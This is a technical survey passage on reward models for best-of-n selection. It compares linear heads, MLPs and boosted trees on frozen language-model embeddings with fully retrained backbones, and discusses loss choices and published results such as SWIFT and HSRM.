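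A third candidate, C, has the embedding (1.5, 0.9). It differs from A by (0.5, 0.5), and the 100 comparisons contain no information about that direction, since raising both weights by the same amount leaves the score gap between A and B unchanged. In the gradient step above, one weight fell by as much as the other rose, so their sum stayed at 0.3. C's lead over A is half that sum, so it stays at 0.15 after any number of such steps. Best-of-n would return C because of the weights' random starting values, and different starting values could have made A win.

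A ridge penalty would pull the sum of the two weights to zero, leaving A and C tied. More generally, along a direction (an eigenvector of I) with information s, the penalty multiplies the estimated weight by roughly s/(s + λ) and changes its variance from 1/s to s/(s + λ)². With λ = 1, a weight with s = 100 shrinks by 1%, a weight with s = 1 loses half its size and three quarters of its variance, and a weight with s = 0 becomes zero. The penalty reduces variance but adds bias. If people prefer C to A, the penalised model can't learn this from comparisons like those between A and B. Ridge can also change which response wins because it shrinks the poorly known directions most, whereas shrinking every weight by the same factor would leave the winner unchanged.

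Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound that shows both sides of this trade. With m comparisons and k embedding components, the error in the weights is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than a constant times

√((k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²m) + λS²)

S is an upper limit on the length of w, and γ shrinks as the possible score gaps grow. The first term falls with more comparisons and rises with the dimension of the embedding. The second term accounts for the error the penalty adds.

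The bound measures error mainly in directions that the comparisons cover, so it can be small while the weights in other directions are far from their true values. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are. A cautious rule that lowers the scores of responses in poorly covered directions has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The example is artificial, but best-of-n also chooses the response with the highest fitted score.

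### When preference is not linear in the embedding

All of these results assume that some set of weights gives the true reward. That assumption fails if a feature makes a response better for one kind of prompt and worse for another.

Suppose one component of the embedding is 1 when a response uses bullet points, and another is 1 when the prompt asks for a condolence letter instead of help with code. Judges prefer bullet points in 80% of comparisons on coding prompts and plain text in 80% of comparisons on letters. Both candidates answer the same prompt, so the component for the type of prompt cancels when their scores are compared, and a single weight for bullet points applies to both types. If 80% of the prompts are about coding, judges choose the bulleted response 68% of the time overall, and the fitted weight is log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. The model will always choose a bulleted condolence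 letter over a plain one. It agrees with 68% of the judges' choices, when a better model could agree with 80%. This error is bias, because more comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.75 more precise.

A third component that is 1 only for bulleted letters would solve the problem. Bullet points could then add 1.39 to the score of a coding answer and subtract 1.39 from the score of a letter. A nonlinear head can compute such combinations, but a linear head can use them only if the embedding already contains them. It may well contain them, because the backbone is a large nonlinear network that reads the prompt and response together. The linear assumption is therefore less restrictive than it looks, but whether it holds for a given backbone and layer has to be tested.

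In their paper on natural language feedback, Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure in Bradley-Terry reward models generally. If most of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, training may raise the weight of those features for every prompt, even where they are irrelevant. A more flexible model could learn when detail matters, given enough examples, but a linear head can't if the embedding represents detail in the same way for every prompt.

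### SWIFT and the hidden states of the answering model

A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, at every layer for every token it writes. A scorer that uses these vectors doesn't need a second language model to read the response. *Reward Inside the Model* (Guo, Wu and Yu, 2025) presented such a scorer, called Efficient Linear Hidden State Reward (ELHSR). *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented the later version, called SWIFT.

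Guo and colleagues first tested whether hidden states encode correctness linearly. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve 3,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and averaged the hidden states over each solution's tokens. For each layer, they reduced the average to 50 dimensions and fitted a linear probe (a linear classifier) to predict whether the solution was correct. On held-out problems, the probes were about 80% accurate at each layer. The model solved 47.2% of test problems in a single attempt, so always guessing "wrong" would be correct only slightly more than half the time.

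However, some of that 80% may come from detecting which problems are hard. A probe that detected only difficulty could predict correctness fairly well across problems, but it would give every candidate for one problem the same score, so it would be useless for best-of-n selection.

SWIFT works on single tokens. For each token t, it joins the hidden states from all the layers into one long vector hₜ. One linear function of hₜ gives the token a reward rₜ, and a second, passed through the logistic function, gives it a gate gₜ between 0 and 1. The score of the response is the weighted average

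R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ

The gate lets the scorer give more weight to the tokens that matter most. If three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 4 and gates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 3.3, compared with a plain average of 1.67. For Llama-3.1-8B, hₜ has 33 × 4,096 components (32 layers and the input embedding). Two weights per component make about 270,000 parameters, less than 0.005% of the size of competing reward models.

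Although both functions are linear, the gate makes the final score nonlinear in the hidden states, so the guarantee of a single solution no longer applies. Without the gate, SWIFT is a linear score on averaged hidden states. That version averaged 54.8% on MATH, compared with 57.5% for the gated version and 52.9% for the best of the larger reward models.

Guo and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each language model and dataset, using 6,000 questions, each with eight solutions generated by that language model. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers on 500 test questions. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and AQuA-RAT contains multiple-choice algebra questions. Eurus-7B is a reward model for reasoning, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same questions and solutions. Skywork 8B is a general reward model, which they used as published.

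| Test (accuracy of a single answer) | Scorer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 | Average over three language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (47.2) | SWIFT | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 57.5 |
| | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | 51.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| | Skywork 8B | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (80.4) | SWIFT | 90.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 89.0 |
| | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | 90.0 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.4 |
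| | Skywork 8B | 89.6 | 89.4 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (53.6) | SWIFT | 69.6 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 69.8 | 67.9 |
| | Skywork 8B | 69.0 | 77.0 | 79.2 | 70.2 |

The first three columns of results are for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column averages over all three values of n and also covers Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B.

SWIFT's lead is large on MATH, where it keeps improving up to 64 candidates. On GSM8K, its average lead over the fine-tuned model is 0.6 points, or three questions in 500, and with Llama-3.1-8B it is behind at 16 and 64 candidates. The fine-tuned model is also weaker than it could be, because the researchers saved computation by training only small additions to its weights (a method called LoRA, here at the low rank of 4). The comparison therefore doesn't show how a fully retrained 7-billion-parameter model would do.

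SWIFT has an advantage over the published reward models because it is trained on outputs from the same model it will be tested on. It learns to predict whether an automatic check will label a solution right or wrong, so the results don't show whether the method could predict human preferences, such as which of two condolence letters people would prefer. The form of the loss seems to matter little, since replacing the right-or-wrong classification loss with a pairwise loss of the Bradley-Terry form lowered the MATH average only from 57.5% to 57.0%.

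SWIFT needs access to the model's internal vectors, which many commercial providers don't offer. Using only the model's output scores for the next token lowered the MATH average to 52.8%. Using four layers instead of all of them barely changed the results. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average over the three datasets was 74.5% with four layers and 74.6% with all.

### What the hidden states contribute

Li and Zhu (2026) continued this work in *HSRM* with a scorer of about 2 million parameters. It takes hidden states only at the ends of reasoning steps and uses a small transformer to combine them, so it is not linear. Among solutions to the same problem, it scored a correct one above an incorrect one about 71% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. Hidden states therefore contain information beyond the problem's difficulty, although the signal for ranking solutions to the same problem is modest.

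Using only the hidden state at the last step, the scorer selected a correct answer from eight candidates 86.1% of the time. The most elaborate version reached 86.9%, a difference within the variation between seeds. A text-only scorer of similar size reached 82.2%, and its ranking of answers to the same problem was close to chance. Li and Zhu attribute the advantage to the hidden states, but the text-only scorer was trained from scratch, while the hidden states came from an extensively pretrained language model. The comparison shows the value of a pretrained representation, but it leaves open whether the answering model's own states are better than another language model's embedding of the same text.

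A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained to check mathematical reasoning, still beat HSRM on harder tests, especially AIME competition problems. For models that reason at length before answering, Li and Zhu found that hidden states from the final answer were more useful than those from the whole text. With Qwen3-4B, restricting HSRM to the final answer raised the share of correct-incorrect pairs it ranked correctly from 67% to 88%. Li and Zhu suggest that states from the middle of the reasoning may reflect mistakes that the model later corrects.

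Simple properties of the text may account for part of these results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on 39 questions, each with four sampled answers that included both right and wrong ones. The probe picked a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only the answer's length, a ratio of lengths, whether there was a final-answer line and whether the text had hit the token limit picked a right answer 35 times. When every candidate had a readable final answer, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the simple selector on 24, a difference too small to show whether the probe detects more than these simple properties. SWIFT might partly rely on similar cues. Guo and colleagues found that the tokens with the most extreme contributions to its scores included the word "answer" and the marker that ends the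 model's turn. An answer cut off at the length limit would lack that marker.

### The choice of layer and comparisons

For a purely linear head, the remaining choices are which embedding to use and which comparisons to train on. Li and colleagues studied both with frozen Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text. They trained the head to score a real image caption above a copy with an error added, such as a red fence described as blue, so they needed no human labels.

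The best layer was always below the last one, by 4 layers in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 12 in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, using the best layer instead of the last added 5.8 points of accuracy on a benchmark of multimodal preferences. Optimiser settings made little difference. All 540 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and loss scale tested gave at least 99.5% accuracy on data like the training data, and choosing among them changed the benchmark result by 0.03 points.

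The comparisons determine what the head rewards, as the equation for λw implies. Li and colleagues trained two heads on different subsets of the altered captions. The heads had nearly equal accuracies on one benchmark, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On a second benchmark, the first head scored 72.0% at detecting invented details and 63.4% on reasoning, while the second scored 78.4% and 56.8%. A head can also learn to reward unwanted features. On a section about safety and bias, the head for the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the one for the 8-billion-parameter model 18.7%. The researchers traced the difference to length, which correlated with the two heads' scores in opposite directions.

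They also retrained a head on a model's own outputs, pairing answers that an automatic check had marked right with ones it had marked wrong. Using this head to choose the best of 16 captions reduced the rate of invented objects by 5.1 points compared with the model's default caption. The heads trained on altered captions had not improved on that default, but they were more accurate on the second benchmark, at 66.9% and 68.2% compared with 61.5% for the retrained head. The caption result supports SWIFT's approach of training on the answering model's own solutions, although the same check for invented objects was used both to label the captions and to measure the improvement.

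Correctness was again easier to learn than preference. On the general questions in the first benchmark, the linear head on the 32-billion-parameter model chose the correct response 72.6% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-4o. Where the labels reflected preference, the head scored 63.6% and GPT-4o scored 69.0%. This is partly because a head trained on altered captions learns about factual errors but very little about taste.

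Changing the training data may not close that gap if the backbone stays frozen. Li and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated dataset of AI feedback. Retraining the backbone as well as the head raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. On the altered captions, the frozen model did as well as the fully retrained one.

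## Small neural networks and boosted trees on fixed embeddings

The linear head that preferred bulleted condolence letters had no feature for that combination. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard small neural network, can build such features during training. With one hidden layer, its score is

r(x, y) = v · max(0, W e(x, y) + c)

Each row of W holds the weights for one hidden unit. The unit takes a weighted sum of the embedding's components, adds a constant from c and replaces a negative result with zero. Without that replacement, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

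In the example, let b be 1 for a response with bullet points and l be 1 for a prompt that asks for a letter. Two hidden units are enough to give the score

1.39b − 2.78 max(0, b + l − 1)

The second unit is 1 for bulleted letters and 0 for everything else, which is the feature that the linear head lacked.

The hidden units make the loss non-convex in the weights, so the solution depends on their random starting values. If the second unit starts with weights that make its sum negative for every training response, its output and gradient are zero throughout, and training can't repair it. Two runs with different seeds can also fit the comparisons equally well but score new responses differently. A linear head with a ridge penalty has only one minimum, so training it to that minimum gives the same weights whatever the seed.

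An MLP also has many more parameters to estimate than a linear head. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical MLP as a three-layer network with 2,048 inputs (the length of a Gemma-2B embedding) and 256 hidden units per layer. The first layer has 524,544 parameters (2,048 × 256 weights and 256 constants), the second has 65,792 and the output layer has 257. The total is 590,593, or 288 times as many.

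Such a head is still quick to train once the embeddings exist. Training it on 10,000 samples and scoring 4,000 took 28 seconds on a CPU, and boosted trees took 8 seconds. Retraining part of Gemma-2B for the same job took 79 minutes on a GPU.

### How boosted trees score a response

A decision tree splits the responses by whether one component of the embedding exceeds a threshold, then splits each group again by another component. Each final group, called a leaf, has a single value. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors in the sum of the previous trees.

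Suppose the training data has 100 comparisons, each between a bulleted and a plain response, 80 about code and 20 about letters. Each comparison gives two examples, a winner with label 1 and a loser with label 0. All responses start with a score of 0, which means a 50% chance of winning. The residual, the label minus the predicted chance, is therefore 0.5 for every winner and −0.5 for every loser.

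The algorithm searches all components and thresholds for the split that reduces the loss most. Here it first separates bulleted responses from plain ones, since bulleted ones won 68 times out of 100. It then splits both groups by type of prompt. The value of each leaf is the sum of its residuals divided by the sum of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of winning.

| Leaf | Responses | Wins | Value in the first tree | Score after many trees |
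|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted code answers | 80 | 64 | 1.2 | 1.39 |
| Plain code answers | 80 | 16 | −1.2 | −1.39 |
| Bulleted letters | 20 | 4 | −1.2 | −1.39 |
| Plain letters | 20 | 16 | 1.2 | 1.39 |

Boosting adds only a fraction of each value to the score. With a fraction of 0.1, the score of a bulleted code answer rises from 0 to 0.12, and its predicted chance of winning rises to 53%. Boosting then fits the next tree to the new residuals, and the scores gradually approach the log-odds in the last column.

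Trees find interactions easily when the first split reduces the loss on its own. If half the prompts had been letters, bulleted and plain responses would each have won half the time. No single split would then have reduced the loss, and the search could have missed the pattern.

Embeddings are difficult for trees more generally because a language model often represents a property as a direction across many components. A tree tests one component at a time, so it has to approximate the direction in steps. This may be why, in *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression* (2024), XGBoost's boosted trees were consistently worse than an MLP at predicting numerical values from the embeddings of T5, a language model, though they beat the MLP on traditional features.

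LightGBM, another library for boosted trees, builds 100 trees with at most 31 leaves each by default. Together they have at most 3,100 leaf values, far fewer than the MLP has parameters. But the algorithm searches 2,048 components for the best split each time, so it has many chances to pick one that fits noise. In *Reusing Embeddings*, averaging ten models generally helped LightGBM more than it helped MLPs, which is consistent with LightGBM fitting more noise.

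### A convergence guarantee for networks

Sun and colleagues proved the first convergence theorem for MLP reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, that preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. The network must also grow with the amount of data in a prescribed way. As the number of comparisons increases, the error in the predicted preference probabilities then goes to zero, and score differences converge to the true reward differences.

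The speed depends on the number of comparisons m, the embedding dimension d and a smoothness index β, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the reward function. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

m^(−(1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d))

where α, between 0 and 1, is larger when near-certain preferences are rarer. Take β = 2 and α = 1. With a two-component embedding, halving the bound takes 2.8 times as many comparisons. With 2,048 components it takes 2^513 times as many, a number with 155 digits. Only a reward function with a smoothness index on the order of the dimension would avoid this. At β = 1,024, four times as many comparisons would do.

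In the bound for linear heads, by contrast, the dimension only multiplies the number of comparisons needed. The theorem shows that an MLP can learn the reward with enough comparisons, but it doesn't explain why one works with 40,000. It doesn't use the possibility that real embeddings vary mainly along a few directions, or that the reward depends on only a few. It also doesn't guarantee that an MLP can learn people's preferences when the embedding omits something they care about, because any head gives the same score to two responses with the same embedding.

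Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses with fairly similar rewards. If p is the probability that one response beats the other, the error in the reward difference is the error in p divided by about p(1 − p). For the same error in p, the reward error is therefore about five times as large when one response wins 95% of the time as when the two are evenly matched.

### Why the right order can be enough

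Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if, for any two responses, the one with the higher true reward also gets the higher score. Their definition includes responses to different prompts, although best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Order consistency is not enough for some kinds of policy training, where the size of the scores also matters.

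Order consistency also requires weaker assumptions about the judges than the Bradley-Terry model does. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a fuller version of the same paper, gives one set of assumptions behind the model. Each response has one true reward, each judge adds a personal bias to it, and the judge picks the response with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the differences between biases have a logistic distribution. For order consistency, Sun and colleagues assume only that judges are right at least half the time, and more often when the gap between the true rewards is larger.

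If judges pick the better response more often than not, then with unlimited data the scorer that agrees with the most labels orders the responses correctly. The paper's formal guarantee is much narrower. For example, if judges are right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair and the model reproduces at least 99.5% of the labels, the model is guaranteed to order 70% of pairs correctly. Adding the two error rates gives a better guarantee, of about 97%. Either calculation is of little use for human labels, because judges often disagree on them.

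### A loss that treats each response separately

Since order is enough, Sun and colleagues can drop the pairwise loss and train their classifier of winners and losers, which scores each response without reference to the other. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(s(preferred)) − log(1 − σ(s(rejected)))

and the score s is the log-odds of winning. If the model classifies both responses correctly, the winner's score is above zero and the loser's below, so the pair is in the right order. The share of wrongly ordered pairs therefore can't exceed the sum of the two classification error rates. It can be much lower, because scores of 2 and 1 put a pair in the right order even though the loser counts as misclassified.

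Each training example is one embedding with one label, so any classifier that outputs a probability can be used. The classifier learns the average probability that a response beats the other responses it could have been compared with. For a given prompt, this probability increases with the true reward, so a flexible enough model trained on enough data ranks the candidates correctly.

The probabilities for pairs may be wrong, though. In the boosting example, the scores for bulleted and plain code answers approach 1.39 and −1.39. With a gap of 2.77, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the bulleted answer a 94% chance of winning, but it actually won 80% of the time. This error doesn't change which answer best-of-n returns.

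Linear heads and boosted trees can both be trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, although Sun and colleagues say that it requires a network that scores both responses and subtracts one score from the other, which makes an MLP "the only viable" choice. Boosting uses only the derivative of the loss with respect to each score. If p is the predicted chance that the preferred response wins, the Bradley-Terry residuals are 1 − p for the preferred response and −(1 − p) for the rejected one, and a tree can fit these like any others. If all scores start at zero, the first residuals are 0.5 and −0.5, as in classification, so the first tree is the same under both losses.

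Search engines have long used boosted rankers of this kind, such as LambdaMART. XGBoost has a pairwise ranking objective, and LightGBM, the library that Sun and colleagues used, has a ranking mode and accepts custom losses. Their claim therefore holds only for standard classifiers used without modification. They trained trees only with the classification loss, so their experiments can't show how trees trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would have done.

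### Which loss selects better responses

The experiments compared three reward models: an MLP with the Bradley-Terry loss, an MLP with the classification loss, and LightGBM with the classification loss. Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B generated the responses, each in its original form and after fine-tuning on demonstrations by GPT-4. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, each with over 40,000 training prompts. All the embeddings came from Gemma-2B.

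Sun and colleagues used gold reward models in place of human judges. A simulated label was correct with probability σ(κ × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' gold scores. By changing κ, they varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They also varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 and repeated everything with five seeds, which took more than 12,000 runs in total. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to each of about 2,300 test prompts, and the gold model scored the picks.

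With 40,000 comparisons and 28 to 30% of labels wrong, the classification models generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry MLP. This was also true with fewer comparisons, and their results declined less as the share of wrong labels rose. The Bradley-Terry MLP was better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, and better or about equal between there and 15%. The classification models also generally did better on two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

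Human labels probably fall in the noisier range. The accuracy ceilings calculated earlier imply that 16 to 27% of the InstructGPT labels and 24.5 to 37% of the labels in Anthropic's comparisons go against the majority. But human errors may not depend only on the gap in gold scores, as the simulated errors do.

That pattern is itself a Bradley-Terry model with all rewards multiplied by κ. The Bradley-Terry loss was therefore based on a correct assumption about the labels, but it still performed worse than the alternative when they were noisy. A wrong assumption about the judges can't explain this, so the remaining explanation is how the models learn from a limited sample.

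Sun and colleagues suggest, after seeing their results, that the classifier has an easier target. A response's average chance of winning varies less than its chance against one particular rival, because averaging over rivals removes some of the variation. However, a target that varies less is not always easier to estimate accurately.

Classification can also be interpreted as a way to reduce variance at the expense of some bias. It ignores which response each one was compared with, although beating a strong response is better evidence of quality than beating a weak one. Bradley-Terry training uses this information, which is valuable when the labels are clean. But when they are noisy, an MLP may fit accidental results of particular pairings, and ignoring the other response may reduce this overfitting.

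The results fit this account only partly. Extra variance should matter less as data accumulates, yet the classification models still did better at 40,000 comparisons and improved more consistently. The settings may also have contributed. The MLPs had hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, or about 2.6 million parameters, which is 66 for each of the 40,000 comparisons. The main protection against overfitting was to stop training when results stopped improving. All runs used the same settings, and a smaller or more strongly regularised Bradley-Terry network might have been less affected by noise.

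The choice of loss mattered little for linear heads trained on human preferences. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained one linear probe on pairs and another on single responses, using the same hidden states. The pairwise probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time and the single-response probe 60.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. If the advantage of classification comes from lower variance, it should shrink for a head with so few weights.

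### Comparing responses to different prompts

Neither loss requires the two responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt, so Sun and colleagues also drew pairs at random from the whole dataset. Reward models trained on these cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons, across both datasets, all six language models and all three kinds of reward model.

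In theory, larger differences in quality produce more accurate labels. Suppose the gap in quality between two responses to the same prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. About 67.5% of labels will then be correct. If quality also varies between prompts, and the gap for cross-prompt pairs has a standard deviation of 2, about 78% will be correct. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt labels if rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape and judges' accuracy rises with the gap at a decreasing rate.

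A comparison between two responses is uninformative when the gap between their rewards is very small or very large. The label is close to a coin toss when the gap is tiny, and almost certain in advance when it is huge. In the simplest case, where one unknown weight determines every gap, the Fisher information is highest when the better response wins about 92% of the time. The advice to compare responses with similar rewards therefore helps avoid very large gaps, but moving from nearly equal pairs to moderately unequal ones also helps.

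Two artificial tests support the explanation. Sun and colleagues used the gold model to rank ten responses to each prompt, then selected either the middle two or the best and the worst. With the middle pairs, same-prompt training often produced reward models that barely improved on the language model's ordinary responses, while cross-prompt training did much better. With the best and worst responses, cross-prompt training's advantage largely disappeared. Randomly drawn pairs had about the same average gap as the middle pairs, so ordinary preference data may be closer to the middle pairs, on which same-prompt training often did poorly.

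People might not be able to supply such cross-prompt labels. A gold model scores every response, so it can compare a condolence letter with a piece of code, but a person might find that comparison meaningless. If the gold model was itself trained on same-prompt comparisons, as most reward models are, its offsets between prompts are arbitrary, and some of the simulated cross-prompt labels reflect those offsets. Cross-prompt comparisons should reduce variance by making labels cleaner, but with human judges they could add bias if people systematically favor responses to certain kinds of prompt.

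### Linear and nonlinear heads on the same embeddings

None of the three reward models in these experiments was linear, so the experiments don't test whether nonlinearity helps. Direct comparisons of linear and nonlinear reward heads on the same frozen embeddings seem to be rare. In one such comparison, SWIFT did somewhat worse on MATH without its gate, but the gate is only mildly nonlinear, and the labels were for correctness.

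*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) tested a related task, using hidden states from Qwen3-4B to estimate the expected reward of the model's own outputs. A linear model with a ridge penalty reached a correlation of 0.834 with the true values, compared with 0.754 to 0.814 for seven MLPs of different sizes. But the best MLP had a slightly smaller average error, 0.117 compared with 0.124 for the linear model.

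Which head is better may depend on the amount of data. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear probes with two-layer MLP probes on frozen language models. On a dataset of 565 examples, the MLP scored lower than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another with 15,384 examples, it scored higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is consistent with the MLP having less bias and more variance, although the two datasets also posed different tasks.

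The type of nonlinear head can also matter. *IntelliAsk* (2026) trained heads on a frozen gpt-oss-20b model to predict human ratings of questions about research papers. With the same pooling of hidden states, an MLP averaged 65% accuracy and a small transformer averaged 72%. The comparison did not include a linear head. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compared linear and nonlinear heads and found the linear one better overall, but it retrained the backbone, which can adapt the embedding to a linear score.

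Better labels may help a simple head more than extra layers would. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B to preference data, froze it and trained linear probes to predict grades given by two stronger language models. The grades covered accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, and each response's score was the average of the five predictions. The method averaged 68.1% across four benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for the adapted model's own Bradley-Terry score. Probes on the last layer alone reached 67.9%, so most of the gain did not come from using several layers. It most likely came from the grades, which carry more information about each response than a record of which one won.

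## Reward models that retrain the whole language model

Most reward models in use put a linear head on a language model backbone and train both. *CRISP* (2026) follows this design with two Qwen3 models, one of 0.6 billion parameters and one of 4 billion. The head starts with random weights and reads the embedding at the last non-padding token. Training adjusts the head and the whole backbone together for two passes over the data, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The network also produces an output at every earlier token, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards those earlier outputs in both training and use.

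### How training changes the embedding

The score is still w · e(x, y), a weighted sum of the embedding's components, but training now adjusts the parameters that produce the embedding as well as w. If p is the predicted probability of the judge's actual choice, the gradient pushes the preferred response's embedding in the direction (1 − p)w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction.

In the earlier example with two components, the weights were (0.8, −0.5), response A had the embedding (1.0, 0.4), B had (0.5, 0.9), and the judge picked B. One gradient step on the head lowered A's predicted chance of winning from 65.7% to 61.9%. If a step of the same size instead changed the two embeddings directly and left the weights fixed, A's embedding would become (0.74, 0.56), B's would become (0.76, 0.74), and A's chance would fall from 65.7% to 51.6%.

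Retraining changes parameters that the backbone applies to every text, so moving one response's embedding also moves the embeddings of similar responses. This lets a retrained model generalise from a comparison, but it also lets a wrong label distort the scores of responses that nobody compared.

Retraining can also remove the failure with condolence letters. The linear head scored bulleted letters higher because no component of the embedding marked bulleted condolence letters, and a retrained backbone can develop such a component. The difference between a "linear" and a "neural" reward model is therefore largely which layers training may change. An MLP head on a frozen backbone adds a few layers and trains only those, while full retraining adjusts dozens of existing layers and needs only a weighted sum at the end.

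Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise between freezing and full retraining. They leave each original weight matrix W unchanged and add the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of 4.2 million. This saves memory and limits how far the backbone can change.

Retraining the whole model does not guarantee a single best solution, and the model has far more parameters than there are comparisons to train on. It avoids simply memorising the labels partly because training starts from pretrained weights and changes them in small steps over one or two passes through the data. *Would I Lie To You?* (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024) adds an explicit penalty for moving away from those weights, proportional to ‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ holds the backbone's original parameters. It works like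 a ridge penalty, but pulls the parameters towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero.

### Frozen and retrained backbones on the same labels

In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues tested when retraining is worthwhile. They compared boosted trees and an MLP, both trained on frozen Gemma-2B embeddings, with a retrained GPT-2 and with Gemma-2B retrained through rank-8 adapters. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. Three language models each wrote ten responses per prompt, and gold reward models labelled randomly chosen pairs. The experiments used 500 to 10,000 pairs, with about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% of the labels wrong.

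The frozen embeddings did as well as or better than retrained Gemma-2B when labels were few or very noisy, and their results varied much less between runs. They matched it throughout on the Harmless data, but on the Helpful data retrained Gemma-2B gained more from additional and cleaner labels and overtook them.

This is roughly what we would expect from the tradeoff between bias and variance. When 45% of labels are wrong, only ten more of every hundred labels are right than wrong, and a flexible model can easily fit the errors. As the labels improve, variance matters less, and the limits of the fixed embedding matter more. The results may differ between the datasets because the original embedding already represents harmlessness well, for instance by marking refusals clearly, but represents helpfulness less well. The experiment did not test that explanation.

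The frozen heads also beat retrained GPT-2 in every setting. That result provides little evidence about the effect of retraining, because GPT-2 is a weaker language model than Gemma-2B. Only the comparison with retrained Gemma-2B uses the same backbone.

The small heads trained in seconds on a CPU, whereas Gemma-2B took 79 minutes on a GPU and GPT-2 took about 15. Testing best-of-500 takes even longer. Sun and colleagues calculate that a study with three language models and two datasets needs 6 million passes through the reward model, which takes over 100 GPU hours if that model has 2 billion parameters. With stored embeddings, a head can score the million responses for one language model and dataset in about a minute.

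In deployment, a frozen head avoids running a second language model only if it takes as input the internal vectors of the model that wrote the response, as SWIFT does. The heads in this experiment use Gemma-2B's embedding even for responses from Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, so Gemma-2B would still have to process every candidate.

Sun and colleagues also give the case against their own proposal. Deep learning has succeeded in many fields by training the representation and the prediction together, and falling computing costs weaken the main argument for freezing the language model. They accept that their position may hold only for a limited time. They also suggest training a general-purpose embedding for reward modelling once and letting others reuse it, which would keep the small heads but give them better inputs.

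The experiment is limited to 10,000 pairs, and its rank-8 adapters may understate what full retraining can do. Another limitation is that its labels come from gold models whose errors depend only on the gap in scores. Retraining had a clearer advantage in Li and colleagues' study of multimodal reward models, where retraining the backbone on 15,000 curated pairs added 11 points of accuracy.

Retraining can also work with few labels if they are clean. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a backbone of 70 billion parameters on only 6,766 comparisons, about ten million parameters per comparison. Its accuracy on RewardBench was above 90%. At least three people had judged most of the pairs, and the researchers had removed those on which the judges disagreed strongly or had no clear preference on average. Counting parameters is therefore a poor way to predict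 whether a retrained model will overfit.

### The head on a trained backbone

A more complex head helps less when the backbone is trained too. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović compared three heads on a language model of 551 million parameters, training the backbone along with each head. The first head was linear, the second passed the embedding through one extra layer, as the older language model BERT does, and the third used a larger block like those inside the backbone. They tried each head with a pairwise loss and with a loss that classifies winners and losers separately, both adjusted to allow for some wrong labels.

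| Loss | Head | Added parameters | GLUE | GPT4All | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Linear | 1,536 | 75.1 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| | One extra layer | 2.4 million | 75.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| | Larger block | 19 million | 75.2 | 57.1 | 57.6 |
| Pairwise | Linear | 1,536 | 75.0 | 57.7 | 54.1 |
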